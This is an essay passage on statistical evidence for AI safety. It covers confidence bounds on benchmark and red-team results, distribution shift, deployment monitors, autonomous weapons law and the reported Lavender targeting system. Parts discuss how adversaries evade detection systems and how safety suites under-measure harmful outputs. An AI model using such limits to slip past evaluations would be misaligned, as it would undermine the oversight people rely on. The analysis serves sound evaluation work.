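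### What evaluations of AI models report

Many evaluations of AI models do not report even the uncertainty of the average. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 17% included any randomly chosen tasks, and 7% consisted entirely of them. The lack of random sampling is arguably the bigger problem. Anyone can add a confidence bound afterwards, but it applies to other tasks only if the tested ones were something like a random sample of them.

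*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, applies a version of the distinction between measured and expected error to benchmarks. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run measures its accuracy on a fixed set of questions with no margin of error. But a court or regulator would nearly always want to know the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

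Missing margins of error also make rankings look more informative than they are. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, now requires at least a confidence interval or a similar measure, and gives full credit only if developers also state how many times they ran the test.

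Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule of three to eight widely used safety test suites, in which a harmful reply counts as a failure. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in one suite, AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would have only a 0.5% chance of passing every prompt. But a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass every prompt 59% of the time. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts, so none of them can show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in 1,000.

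The true bounds are probably higher, because people often write many prompts from the same template. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a suite has only about 29% of its apparent size. AdvBench would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%. (This is only an approximation.)

Developers' reports often lack the numbers for such a calculation. In the nine that Kaur examined, only one result came with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, which implies a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers therefore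 cannot calculate the failure rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

Sampling the same prompt several times is useful, but a few samples provide little information about how often that prompt produces a failure. In one of the evaluations in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model answered every prompt three times, and several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. Even if the three answers to a prompt are independent, the absence of failures only shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that prompt is below 63%. The evaluation may still give a reasonable estimate of the average failure rate over thousands of answers.

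### What a lawyer can say

Suppose the lawnmower injures someone, and the manufacturer's lawyer has a test in which the camera recognised all 2,995 feet. The lawyer can say that if the camera missed more than one in 1,000 feet of the kind tested, it would have had less than a 5% chance of recognising them all. This is useful evidence, and much better than saying only that "no failures were observed", which would be equally true after 20 photographs without a miss.

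The lawyer cannot say that the camera has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Suppose companies submit 1,000 cameras, of which 900 miss slightly more than one foot in 1,000 and 100 never miss. All 100 perfect cameras pass the test, but so do about 45 of the others. About 31% of the cameras that pass are therefore worse than the limit, even though the test has 95% confidence. A judge who must decide whether a camera more likely than not meets the limit needs to know something about the cameras companies typically submit, which is the kind of prior evidence Bayesians ask for.

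The bound also does not show that the camera probably detected this particular foot. The victim may have been wearing green boots in long grass, and the camera could miss nearly every green boot while staying under one miss in 1,000 overall. The lawyer would need tests with green boots and evidence that the garden resembled the test gardens. And if people are entitled to expect a miss rate lower than one in 1,000, proving that the camera stays below one in 1,000 does not prove that the mower is safe enough.

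The victim's lawyer can misuse the bound too. If the manufacturer tested only 20 photographs and the camera missed none, the bound is about 14%. The manufacturer therefore sold a machine with blades after a test that a camera missing one foot in eight would pass about 7% of the time, but the bound does not show that this camera misses 14% of feet, or even that it misses any.

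## Expected use and distribution shift

The camera recognised all 2,995 feet in the test photographs, which gives a confidence bound of one miss in 1,000, but only for the mix of gardens, shoes and weather in those photographs. The legal standard applies to the machine's expected use, which people describe in words. Many mixes of cases can fit one description, and the machine may have a different error rate in each.

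### How the law describes use

States review a weapon for its "normal or expected use", not for every possible misuse. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) explains that the expected use depends on an army's tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures as well as on the weapon's design. A weapon may therefore pass its review for one use and fail for another. For example, a weapon with a very wide destructive radius may be difficult to use lawfully against targets among civilians.

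Product law is stricter about misuse. The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Advertising counts as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so a company that advertises a broader use than its manual describes can hardly rely on the manual. The provider must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a company intends its collapsed-lung program for adults, but tired doctors will predictably try it on a child, the company must consider that risk too.

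The difference makes some sense, because armies train and command the people who use their weapons, while manufacturers have little control over their customers. But sending a weapon to a new region is not misuse, and it may affect the error rate more than any misuse would.

Article 10 is the closest the AI Act comes to describing a mix of cases. It requires the data to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. It identifies which differences the company should consider, but not how often each kind of case should occur. For example, an emergency department and a routine screening clinic both take "chest X-rays of adults", but collapsed lungs are far more common in the emergency department.

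People who follow the same written procedure can still collect different mixes of examples. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to random error in counts of how many online workers agreed that a photograph matched its label. Both collections depended on these counts, and the error had made the new photographs harder than the replicators intended. After correcting for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Someone reading a description of the two collections would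 not have expected such a difference.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can change the inputs, the frequencies of different cases, or the relation between an input and its correct answer.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine a targeting model that trains on vehicles in forests and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The correct label for a tank is the same in both places, but the tank looks different against sand. Varied training data may not be enough to prevent this. In another of their scenarios, developers train a model on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting the model to do better there, it may get worse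 in landscapes that were in its training data but not in the validation tests.

Label shift is a change in how often each kind of case occurs, while each kind looks the same as before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The US Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot's performance compared nine missile engagements with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen sometimes. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so this problem is not limited to learned systems.

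Under concept shift, the input stays the same but the correct answer changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A sensor might record the same image of the bus in both periods, although the bus is a lawful target in the first and a protected object in the second. Better image recognition would not help, because the image does not show how the bus is being used.

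The three often occur together. In autumn, leaves change how a lawn looks, and more people wear boots.

### How far the error rate can rise

The total variation distance measures how much two mixes differ. Write P for the test mix and Q for the mix in use. For any set of cases A, P(A) is the share of cases in the test mix that belong to A, and Q(A) is the share in use. The distance is the largest gap between these shares for any possible set:

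TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|.

A case here means an input together with its correct answer, so the distance covers all three kinds of shift. The system's mistakes also form a set of cases. Their share therefore cannot differ between the two mixes by more than the distance, which gives the bound

error in use ≤ error in the test mix + TV(P, Q).

Suppose a system gets 100 of 100,000 test cases wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. Then 2% of the mix changes, replacing 2,000 cases with others. In the worst case, the system got all 2,000 old cases right and gets all 2,000 new ones wrong. It then makes 2,100 mistakes, an error rate of 2.1%, or 21 times the original. If it gets only a tenth of the new cases wrong, the rate rises to about 0.3%.

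More testing on the old mix barely lowers the bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, about 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% confidence bound of 0.1%. Adding the 2% for the shift raises it to 2.1%, and three million such tests would reduce that total only to 2.0001%. A manufacturer who wants to certify a failure rate of one in 1,000 by this method needs a distance of less than 0.1% between the old and new mixes, no matter how many tests it runs.

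The bound is often far too pessimistic, and testers can do better if they know what changed. Suppose the lawnmower's camera misses 0.5% of feet on bare grass and 10% on fallen leaves, and 5% of the test photographs show leaves. It then misses just under 1% overall. If leaves appear in 40% of cases in autumn, the distance is 35% and the bound is about 36%. But if the camera still has the same error rate on each surface, the overall rate is

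0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.3%.

This is why separate error rates for named conditions are useful. A buyer with a leafy garden can use them to recalculate the average for their own conditions, which they couldn't do with the overall rate alone.

### Why the distance is seldom known

Before a product goes on sale or an army uses a weapon, the cases it will meet have not happened yet, so testers cannot measure how much they differ from the test cases. Measuring this difference is hard even afterwards. No two photographs are identical, so if testers treat each one as its own kind of case, any two collections differ by 100%, even two random halves of the same collection. Testers therefore have to group the photographs, for instance by season or type of ground. Grouping can hide differences but cannot create them, so apart from sampling error, the true difference is at least as large as the measured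 one.

Correct labels also take a lot of work, since somebody has to check every photograph. Unlabeled photographs are much easier to collect, and developers can use them to detect changes in the inputs. If 2% of the photographs from customers' gardens show snow and none of the test photographs did, a random sample of 150 customer photographs has about a 95% chance of including snow. Developers can also train a second program to tell test photographs from customers' photographs. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal number of new photographs from each source, the inputs differ by at least 2 × 60% − 100%, or 20%. The difference may be harmless, such as a slightly bluer lens. If the program does no better than chance, the inputs may still differ in a way it failed to learn.

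Unlabelled data can even reveal new frequencies if nothing else has changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) showed how in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Suppose the collapsed-lung program finds 96% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 5% of other X-rays. At a new hospital it flags 9.55% of all X-rays. If π is the share of X-rays there that show a collapsed lung, then

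0.96π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.0955,

so π is 5%. No doctor had to label a single X-ray from the new hospital. But if the hospital has a new scanner that causes more false alarms, the program might flag the same 9.55% with far fewer collapsed lungs. The calculation would still give 5%.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether the relation between input and answer has changed. For example, taking more photographs of the outside of a bus would not show whether it was carrying soldiers or schoolchildren on a given day, so someone has to find out by other means.

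### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

Distribution shift causes a further problem because training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

They introduced the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people an infected person infects each day and D is how many days that person stays infectious. For example, a disease with β = 0.4 and D = 5 and one with β ≈ 0.27 and D = 15 both have a growth rate of 0.2, so early case numbers look the same for both. But if nobody intervenes, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second.

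The team then trained 50 copies of an image recognition network on the same photographs by the same method, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were about 76% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. The researchers found similar problems in medical systems, including one for detecting eye disease, when it was tested on pictures from a type of camera absent from its training data.

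The experiment is from 2020, and newer models perform much better on blurred or pixelated pictures, but the argument does not depend on that weakness. If two models give the same answers throughout the test mix, no number of further tests from that mix can distinguish them. A manufacturer who retrains the mower's camera with new random numbers may get the same score but a different miss rate on wet leaves. A certificate that relies only on the score would cover both versions. Testers can distinguish them with photographs of wet leaves, but only if someone thinks to test for that case.

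### Predicting a loss of accuracy

Developers want to estimate a system's accuracy in use without labelling new cases. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) did this using the model's confidence. Suppose the mower's camera is right on 98% of the test photographs. The developers choose a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 98% of those photographs. If its confidence exceeds the threshold on only 90% of the photographs from a new garden, they estimate an accuracy of 90% there. In the team's experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

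The same researchers proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Without assumptions about the shift, working out a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. Their own method fails if the camera starts making wrong predictions with high confidence, for instance because it has learned that feet are never green.

The later paper *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to check whether a model is still accurate enough, given a maximum acceptable drop in accuracy. The method uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and compares these estimates between labelled test data and unlabelled data from users. A statistical test then decides whether there is enough evidence that accuracy has fallen by no more than the permitted margin.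 This would suit a regulator quite well, because the user has to show that the system is still good enough, and a lack of evidence does not count as success. But the estimates must remain accurate in the new setting, and confirming that requires some labels from that setting.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use underspecification in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. Their method compares the model in use with alternatives that also fit the training data. If their outputs begin to differ unusually often on new cases, the training data probably did not determine the right answer, and the method raises an alarm. It is meant to ignore harmless changes, such as the bluer lens. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. But models that all make the same mistake will agree, so the bus would not set off the alarm.

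Manufacturers can use these methods to decide when to collect labels. A few hundred labelled cases from the new setting then support a direct estimate. The methods cannot certify a system before sale, because they need data from actual use, and they may detect a problem only after someone has been hurt.

### An enemy who chooses the cases

An enemy looks for the cases that a weapon gets wrong, whereas a garden changes for reasons unrelated to the weaknesses of the mower's camera. The ICRC lists hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than similar systems in peacetime.

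In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a system to detect people while US Marines walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human guard would probably have found the box suspicious. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, so it missed Marines who didn't look like that.

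An average error rate means little against such an opponent. Suppose a weapon always mistakes one type of inflatable decoy for a tank, makes no other mistakes, and meets this decoy in 0.1% of test cases. Its measured error rate is 0.1%. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put one decoy beside every tank, and half of the objects the weapon then selects will be decoys. If some of the decoys stand next to blocks of flats, the error may also kill civilians. (An enemy can also make small, carefully designed changes to an image, which are harder for people to notice.)

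An enemy can also change which objects the weapon should classify as military. If the enemy starts moving rockets in ordinary delivery vans, some vans become military objectives while thousands of identical ones remain civilian. Retraining the weapon to strike vans would not solve this problem and would make the weapon more dangerous to civilians.

Monitoring is also less useful in war. An enemy can behave as the testers expected until the day of an attack, so data collected earlier would not reveal the change. Labels are scarce because few people can safely inspect a burnt-out vehicle to see what it was. The December 2025 text from the Geneva talks called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use, and the ICRC welcomed a later draft's reference to testing in realistic and variable environments. Varied tests do help, but an enemy can create conditions that the testers did not include.

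A change in the enemy's behaviour may not lead to a new legal review. Buchan would require one after a material change to the weapon or to how the armed forces use it, or after a change in the state's legal obligations, but rejects continuous review throughout the weapon's life. British policy, which Buchan quotes, requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". But if the enemy starts using decoys, the weapon, the armed forces' use of it and the law all stay the same. Australia plans to also review autonomous weapons while they are in service, which would give reviewers a better chance of responding to such changes.

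### Narrowing the world to fit the test

Regulators can restrict a machine to situations like those in the test, instead of testing it for every situation. For self-driving cars, engineers define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the system may operate, such as places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, originally allowed the system to drive only at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Regulators raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour in 2022.

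The limit on roads removes many difficult cases. A car on a motorway may still meet a pedestrian, such as someone whose car has broken down, but far less often than in a city. The domain therefore reduces the possible distance, in the bound, between the test mix and the mix in use. If the 2% of changed cases from the earlier example all lie outside the domain, and the car never drives in them, its error rate stays at 0.1%. If the car fails to notice a tenth of them and so drives in them, the rate may be about 0.3%.

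Listing a system's intended conditions in a manual doesn't stop drivers from using it in other conditions. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot for highways with limited access, which have no such crossings, but drivers could also use it elsewhere. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Florida in 2019, again killing its driver. Using Autopilot on such a road was certainly foreseeable, even though Tesla's manual didn't recommend it.

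The car also needs something safe to do when conditions change. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. There were so many requests at once that some cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic. This might have delayed an ambulance, but a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that moves based on a guess.

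The ICRC (2019) cited civilian standards and operational constraints for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars to support its views on autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that limits these weapons' targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and confines their use to situations where no civilians are present.

The limit on targets mainly addresses changes in the correct answer. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank normally remains a military objective, whereas a bus may be one only briefly. Tanks also look less like civilian vehicles, which makes them easier for the sensor to distinguish. The December text restricted the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft left out the limit to military objectives by nature.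 The ICRC asked states to restore it.

Limits on area and duration reduce how many unfamiliar cases the weapon encounters. Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every hour, and the weapon wrongly selects 1% of them. It would encounter 1,000 civilian vehicles if it searched 100 square kilometres for ten hours, and would wrongly select an average of 10. If it searched four square kilometres for half an hour, it would encounter two and wrongly select an average of 0.02. If the true error rate turns out to be 20%, the averages are 200 and 0.4. The smaller operation could still select a civilian vehicle, but underestimating the error rate adds far fewer wrong selections. A commander's information about the area is also less likely to go out of date in half an hour than in ten hours.

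A cap on engagements limits the number of wrong strikes, whatever mix of cases the weapon meets. Even if its test results were worthless, a weapon that can strike only three times can make at most three wrong strikes, though each may kill many people.

Excluding civilians is the strongest of these limits, because it makes the weapon's ability to recognise them much less important. The commander must instead have evidence that no civilians will be in the area, which patrols, barriers and surveillance can provide. This works well on the open sea, where a ship's crew can watch the surrounding water, and in a minefield if the fence around it holds, but badly in a city during an evacuation, when nobody knows who has stayed behind. Excluding civilians also does nothing for surrendering or wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects.

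The ICRC argues that its proposed limits follow present practice, which suggests that they would restrict armed forces only modestly today. But it also reports in the same paper that armed forces are developing these weapons for more kinds of targets and situations, so the limits would rule out some of the uses that armies now want most. An enemy could also move its tanks into towns or replace them with vans, knowing that the other side's autonomous weapons are not allowed to attack in towns or target vans. The attacker would then have to use other weapons, send more soldiers or wait.

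Narrow limits on use also reduce manufacturers' sales. A lawnmower that runs only on dry grass, in daylight and in an empty garden can be safe with a fairly poor camera, but it will sell badly in a wet country such as Scotland. The makers can widen the limits step by step as they collect test results from wetter gardens, much as regulators raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping.

Some weapons may have no safe fallback comparable to a car stopping at the side of the road. A drone that leaves its permitted area can destroy itself over an empty field, and the December text called for deactivation or self-destruct mechanisms. But for a gun that protects a ship against missiles, switching off may be the most dangerous response. If the gun stops firing whenever it detects something unfamiliar, an enemy can disable it by sending an unfamiliar object ahead of the missile.

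## What a commander must be able to foresee

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of surprises, but a commander must still decide whether a particular attack would be lawful. The rules for this decision concern what is expected to happen, as judged at the moment of attack.

The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" from an attack against the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. The ICRC includes indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if it is reasonably foreseeable, so a commander planning to bomb an electricity substation has to consider the patients in a hospital that depends on it. The military advantage must be substantial and fairly immediate, so speculative gains do not count.

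Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, even if the expected harm is not excessive. They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. Suppose bombing a fuel depot would kill two cleaners by day and nobody at night. Two deaths may not be excessive if the depot supplies a whole division. But if the attacker loses nothing by waiting until dark, bombing it by day is still unlawful.

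"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Chatham House (2018) points out that some attacks are carefully planned, while others respond to events during battle. The same rules apply to both, but a planner with a week to prepare can gather more information and take more precautions than a platoon under fire.

### The reasonably well-informed person

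Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him over a campaign of shelling and sniping against civilians. Its judgment, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), sets out the usual test for proportionality. Judges ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

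Under this test, a reasonable person would have looked at the map, so failing to look is no defence, but an attacker misled by good but mistaken intelligence may have one. The judges applied the test to two shells that hit a crowd at a football match in June 1993. About half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges found that the attacker would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians, according to the ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003).

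The judges noted that the rule refers to what attackers expect and anticipate, not to the actual results. They also cited a declaration by Germany that rejects hindsight. Judging by results would condemn a careful commander who was unlucky and excuse a careless one who shelled a school that happened to be empty. (Civil courts also ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but mainly to decide who pays.)

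To convict someone of a war crime, the prosecution had to prove that the attacker acted wilfully; a poor forecast alone was not enough. The tribunal counted recklessness as wilful, but not mere negligence. An attack can therefore break the proportionality rule without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

The information available to a commander using a learned system includes its test results, which raises the question of how much of them the commander must know. A report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), found broad agreement that users need some knowledge of how an autonomous weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States disagreed about the standard of knowledge and about how far in advance users can or must make their assessments.

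### "Any and all possible strikes"

In the ICRC's view, whenever an autonomous weapon selects and engages something, it carries out an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. The user must therefore ensure at activation that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

An error rate does not show this. Suppose that 99.5% of a weapon's engagements are correct and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 engagements is

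1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The average number of wrong strikes is one, with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. If the commander stops after ten engagements, the chance of a wrong strike is about 5%.

To keep the chance of at least one error at 5% over all 200 engagements, the weapon could make no more than about one error in 3,900 engagements. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 11,700 independent test engagements without an error. No number of tests would allow the commander to say that every possible strike would be lawful.

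If the errors occur together, as with the 300 identical trucks, the average may still be one wrong strike, but the chance of any wrong strike falls to as little as 0.5%. A commander who wanted to avoid any error would prefer such a weapon, while one who feared a massacre would prefer one whose errors are independent.

The ICRC may not mean its phrase so literally, since the same paper proposes that users should be able to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. A more workable reading is that commanders must consider every kind of strike they can reasonably foresee. If a weapon may strike tanks on a road, tanks in a repair yard and tanks beside a clinic, an attack on each must be lawful, even if most of the tanks are on the road. This reading makes sense of the word "all" without requiring a machine that never fails, although a commander who has read the test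 report can foresee errors too.

### Weighing errors or forbidding them

Suppose the commander expects one wrong strike in 200 and thinks it would kill three civilians. One approach is to count those three deaths as expected harm, add them to the expected deaths of people near the correctly chosen targets, and compare the total with the advantage of destroying 199 military vehicles. A higher error rate then makes the weapon harder to justify.

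The calculation depends on how much of the operation counts as one attack. Some states assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as strikes on the radars of a single air defence system, but otherwise wants a separate assessment of each. The chance of error in a single strike is one in 200, and few people would say they "expect" something so unlikely. A commander who assessed the strikes one at a time could therefore find no expected harm from errors 200 times in a row, while being fairly sure that the operation would include a wrong strike. Multiplying the chance of error by the harm avoids this problem, because 0.015 expected deaths per strike add up to three over 200 strikes.

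The other approach treats a wrong strike as a failure of distinction, which no military advantage can excuse. Proportionality covers incidental harm, which most naturally means harm to people near a military target. A family in a truck that the weapon mistakes for a military one is inside the vehicle being attacked. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, Sari describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on incidental civilian harm. If mistaken strikes fall outside the rule, staying below the ceiling does not make them lawful. The ICRC says that activating a weapon is an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, even if the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature. A commander facing a 63% chance of a wrong strike should arguably expect a civilian vehicle to trigger the weapon.

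Applied strictly, this approach gives armies a reason not to test their weapons. An army that measured an error rate of 0.5% could not use the weapon, while one that measured nothing could claim to expect no errors. The Galić test largely removes that reason, since a reasonably well-informed person would ask for test results before sending a weapon against 200 vehicles.

The strict approach also requires more than the Galić judgment does. According to the ICTY, nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. A similar standard for vehicles would allow some errors. A commander can reasonably believe of each of the 200 targets that it is military while believing that at least one is not, just as a careful author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

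Weighing the harm therefore seems right when the error rate is low enough for the commander to hold a reasonable belief about each target. If the rate is too high for that, the attack is unlawful without any weighing. The law does not specify the error rate that separates these cases, and further testing would not determine it.

The duty to take precautions requires no such line, because it depends on how the available options compare. Suppose a person checking the weapon's camera for a minute before each strike would stop three out of four wrong strikes. The average number of wrong strikes falls from 1 to 0.25, and the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 22%. If the targets are parked vehicles and the army has a working radio link, skipping this check is hard to defend, however low the original rate. If the targets are missiles that will arrive in seconds, the check is impossible. The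 ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed.

### Soldiers and bombs

The law does not require a general to guarantee that no soldier will shoot a civilian by mistake. When in doubt, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian, and they may consider the person's clothing, activity, age and sex. But a soldier who makes a reasonable mistake has not committed a war crime.

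Even a serious mistake may not be a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The American military's investigation found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. It did not find that they had committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital.

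Guided bombs also fail. If one in 200 loses its guidance, an air force that drops 200 has the same 63% chance of at least one failure. Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would probably rule out using such bombs in or near any city. The ICRC's own comparison with guided munitions sets a lower standard. The user must understand how a bomb can fail and take this into account. This includes knowing whether it follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can block a laser and jamming can disrupt a satellite signal.

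There are still reasons to hold an autonomous weapon to a higher standard. A person who aims a bomb has chosen the target, and a soldier who notices a child may hesitate at the last moment. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody watching who could notice the child and hesitate. Every copy of a learned system may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake is limited to that soldier.

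These differences justify more precautions, but not a demand for perfection. If a weapon made fewer wrong strikes than soldiers would in the same place, banning it because of its known errors could leave civilians worse off. Showing that it made fewer would require error rates for soldiers under comparable conditions, which are much harder to measure than a machine's.

### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marks suspected militants, is a hard case because its reported error rate is high. It produces recommendations for people and does not fire weapons, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes tools of this kind. The ordinary rules on attacks still apply to the people who use it.

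+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found the program was right about 90% of them. The army then approved its large-scale use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, which would not catch any man the program had marked by mistake.

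The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. They say they do not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that the "system" is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They also say that it is not a list of people whom the army may attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each target individually. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document how far the army relied on such tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

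The disagreement over the analysts matters more than the 10% figure. Suppose the program marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly. If analysts catch nine of the ten mistakes and approve everyone else, about 1% of the approved targets are wrong. If they only check for a man's voice, nearly 10% may be wrong. A test of the program alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. That would require testing the program and the analysts together, under the time pressure of a real operation.

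The reported test was better than many because it used a random sample. If it covered 400 people and found 40 mistakes, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate would be about 13%, so chance error would be fairly small. It is more troubling that, according to one officer, on days without enough targets the army later lowered the score at which it would attack. The original sample can't be used to estimate the error rate among the people this added. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrongly marked. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 40% are wrongly marked, the overall error rate is 25%.

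The test also depended on what the testers counted as correct. According to a source who worked with the team that trained the program, the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the testers used the same definition, they would have marked the program correct when it identified some civilians as operatives. The sample could not show who would be carrying a phone a month later. The officers said people in Gaza often changed phones or gave them to relatives, so a strike could hit the wrong person even if the program had scored the original owner correctly.

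The 10% error rate is at least the right kind of figure for an officer deciding whether to attack someone on the list, because it is the share of marked people who were marked by mistake. If the same mistakes were measured as a share of Gaza's civilians, the rate would be only about one in 600.

Neither the treaties nor the Galić judgment gives a percentage, so they don't settle whether a 90% chance of being right makes it reasonable to believe that a particular person is a militant. But the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target gives a fairly clear answer in this case. The officers said that the army often attacked people in their homes at night. Such a strike may have to happen quickly once someone comes home, but an analyst could have examined the evidence when that person was first put on the list. If the officers' account is accurate, the army left out a check that was feasible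 at least some of the time.

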